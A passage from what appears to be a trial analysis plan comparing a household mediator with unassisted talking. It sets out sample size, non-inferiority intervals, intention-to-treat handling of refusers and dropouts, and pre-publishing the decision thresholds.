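The main result, at week four, counts households, so it needs no correction for correlated answers. If 70 percent of households in both arms keep to their division, 150 households per arm give the mediator an 80 percent chance of passing. If 68 percent kept to their division with the mediator and 70 percent did after talking, the mediator would pass, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +8 points. At 62 percent it would fail, with an interval from about −19 to +3, even though that difference is not statistically significant.

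Households that refuse the proposal stay in the mediator's arm for the analysis, since leaving them out would mean comparing the most willing households with everybody else. A household that stops answering counts as one that stopped following its division. The provider should publish these rules and the thresholds before the first household signs up, so that it can't choose them to suit the results.
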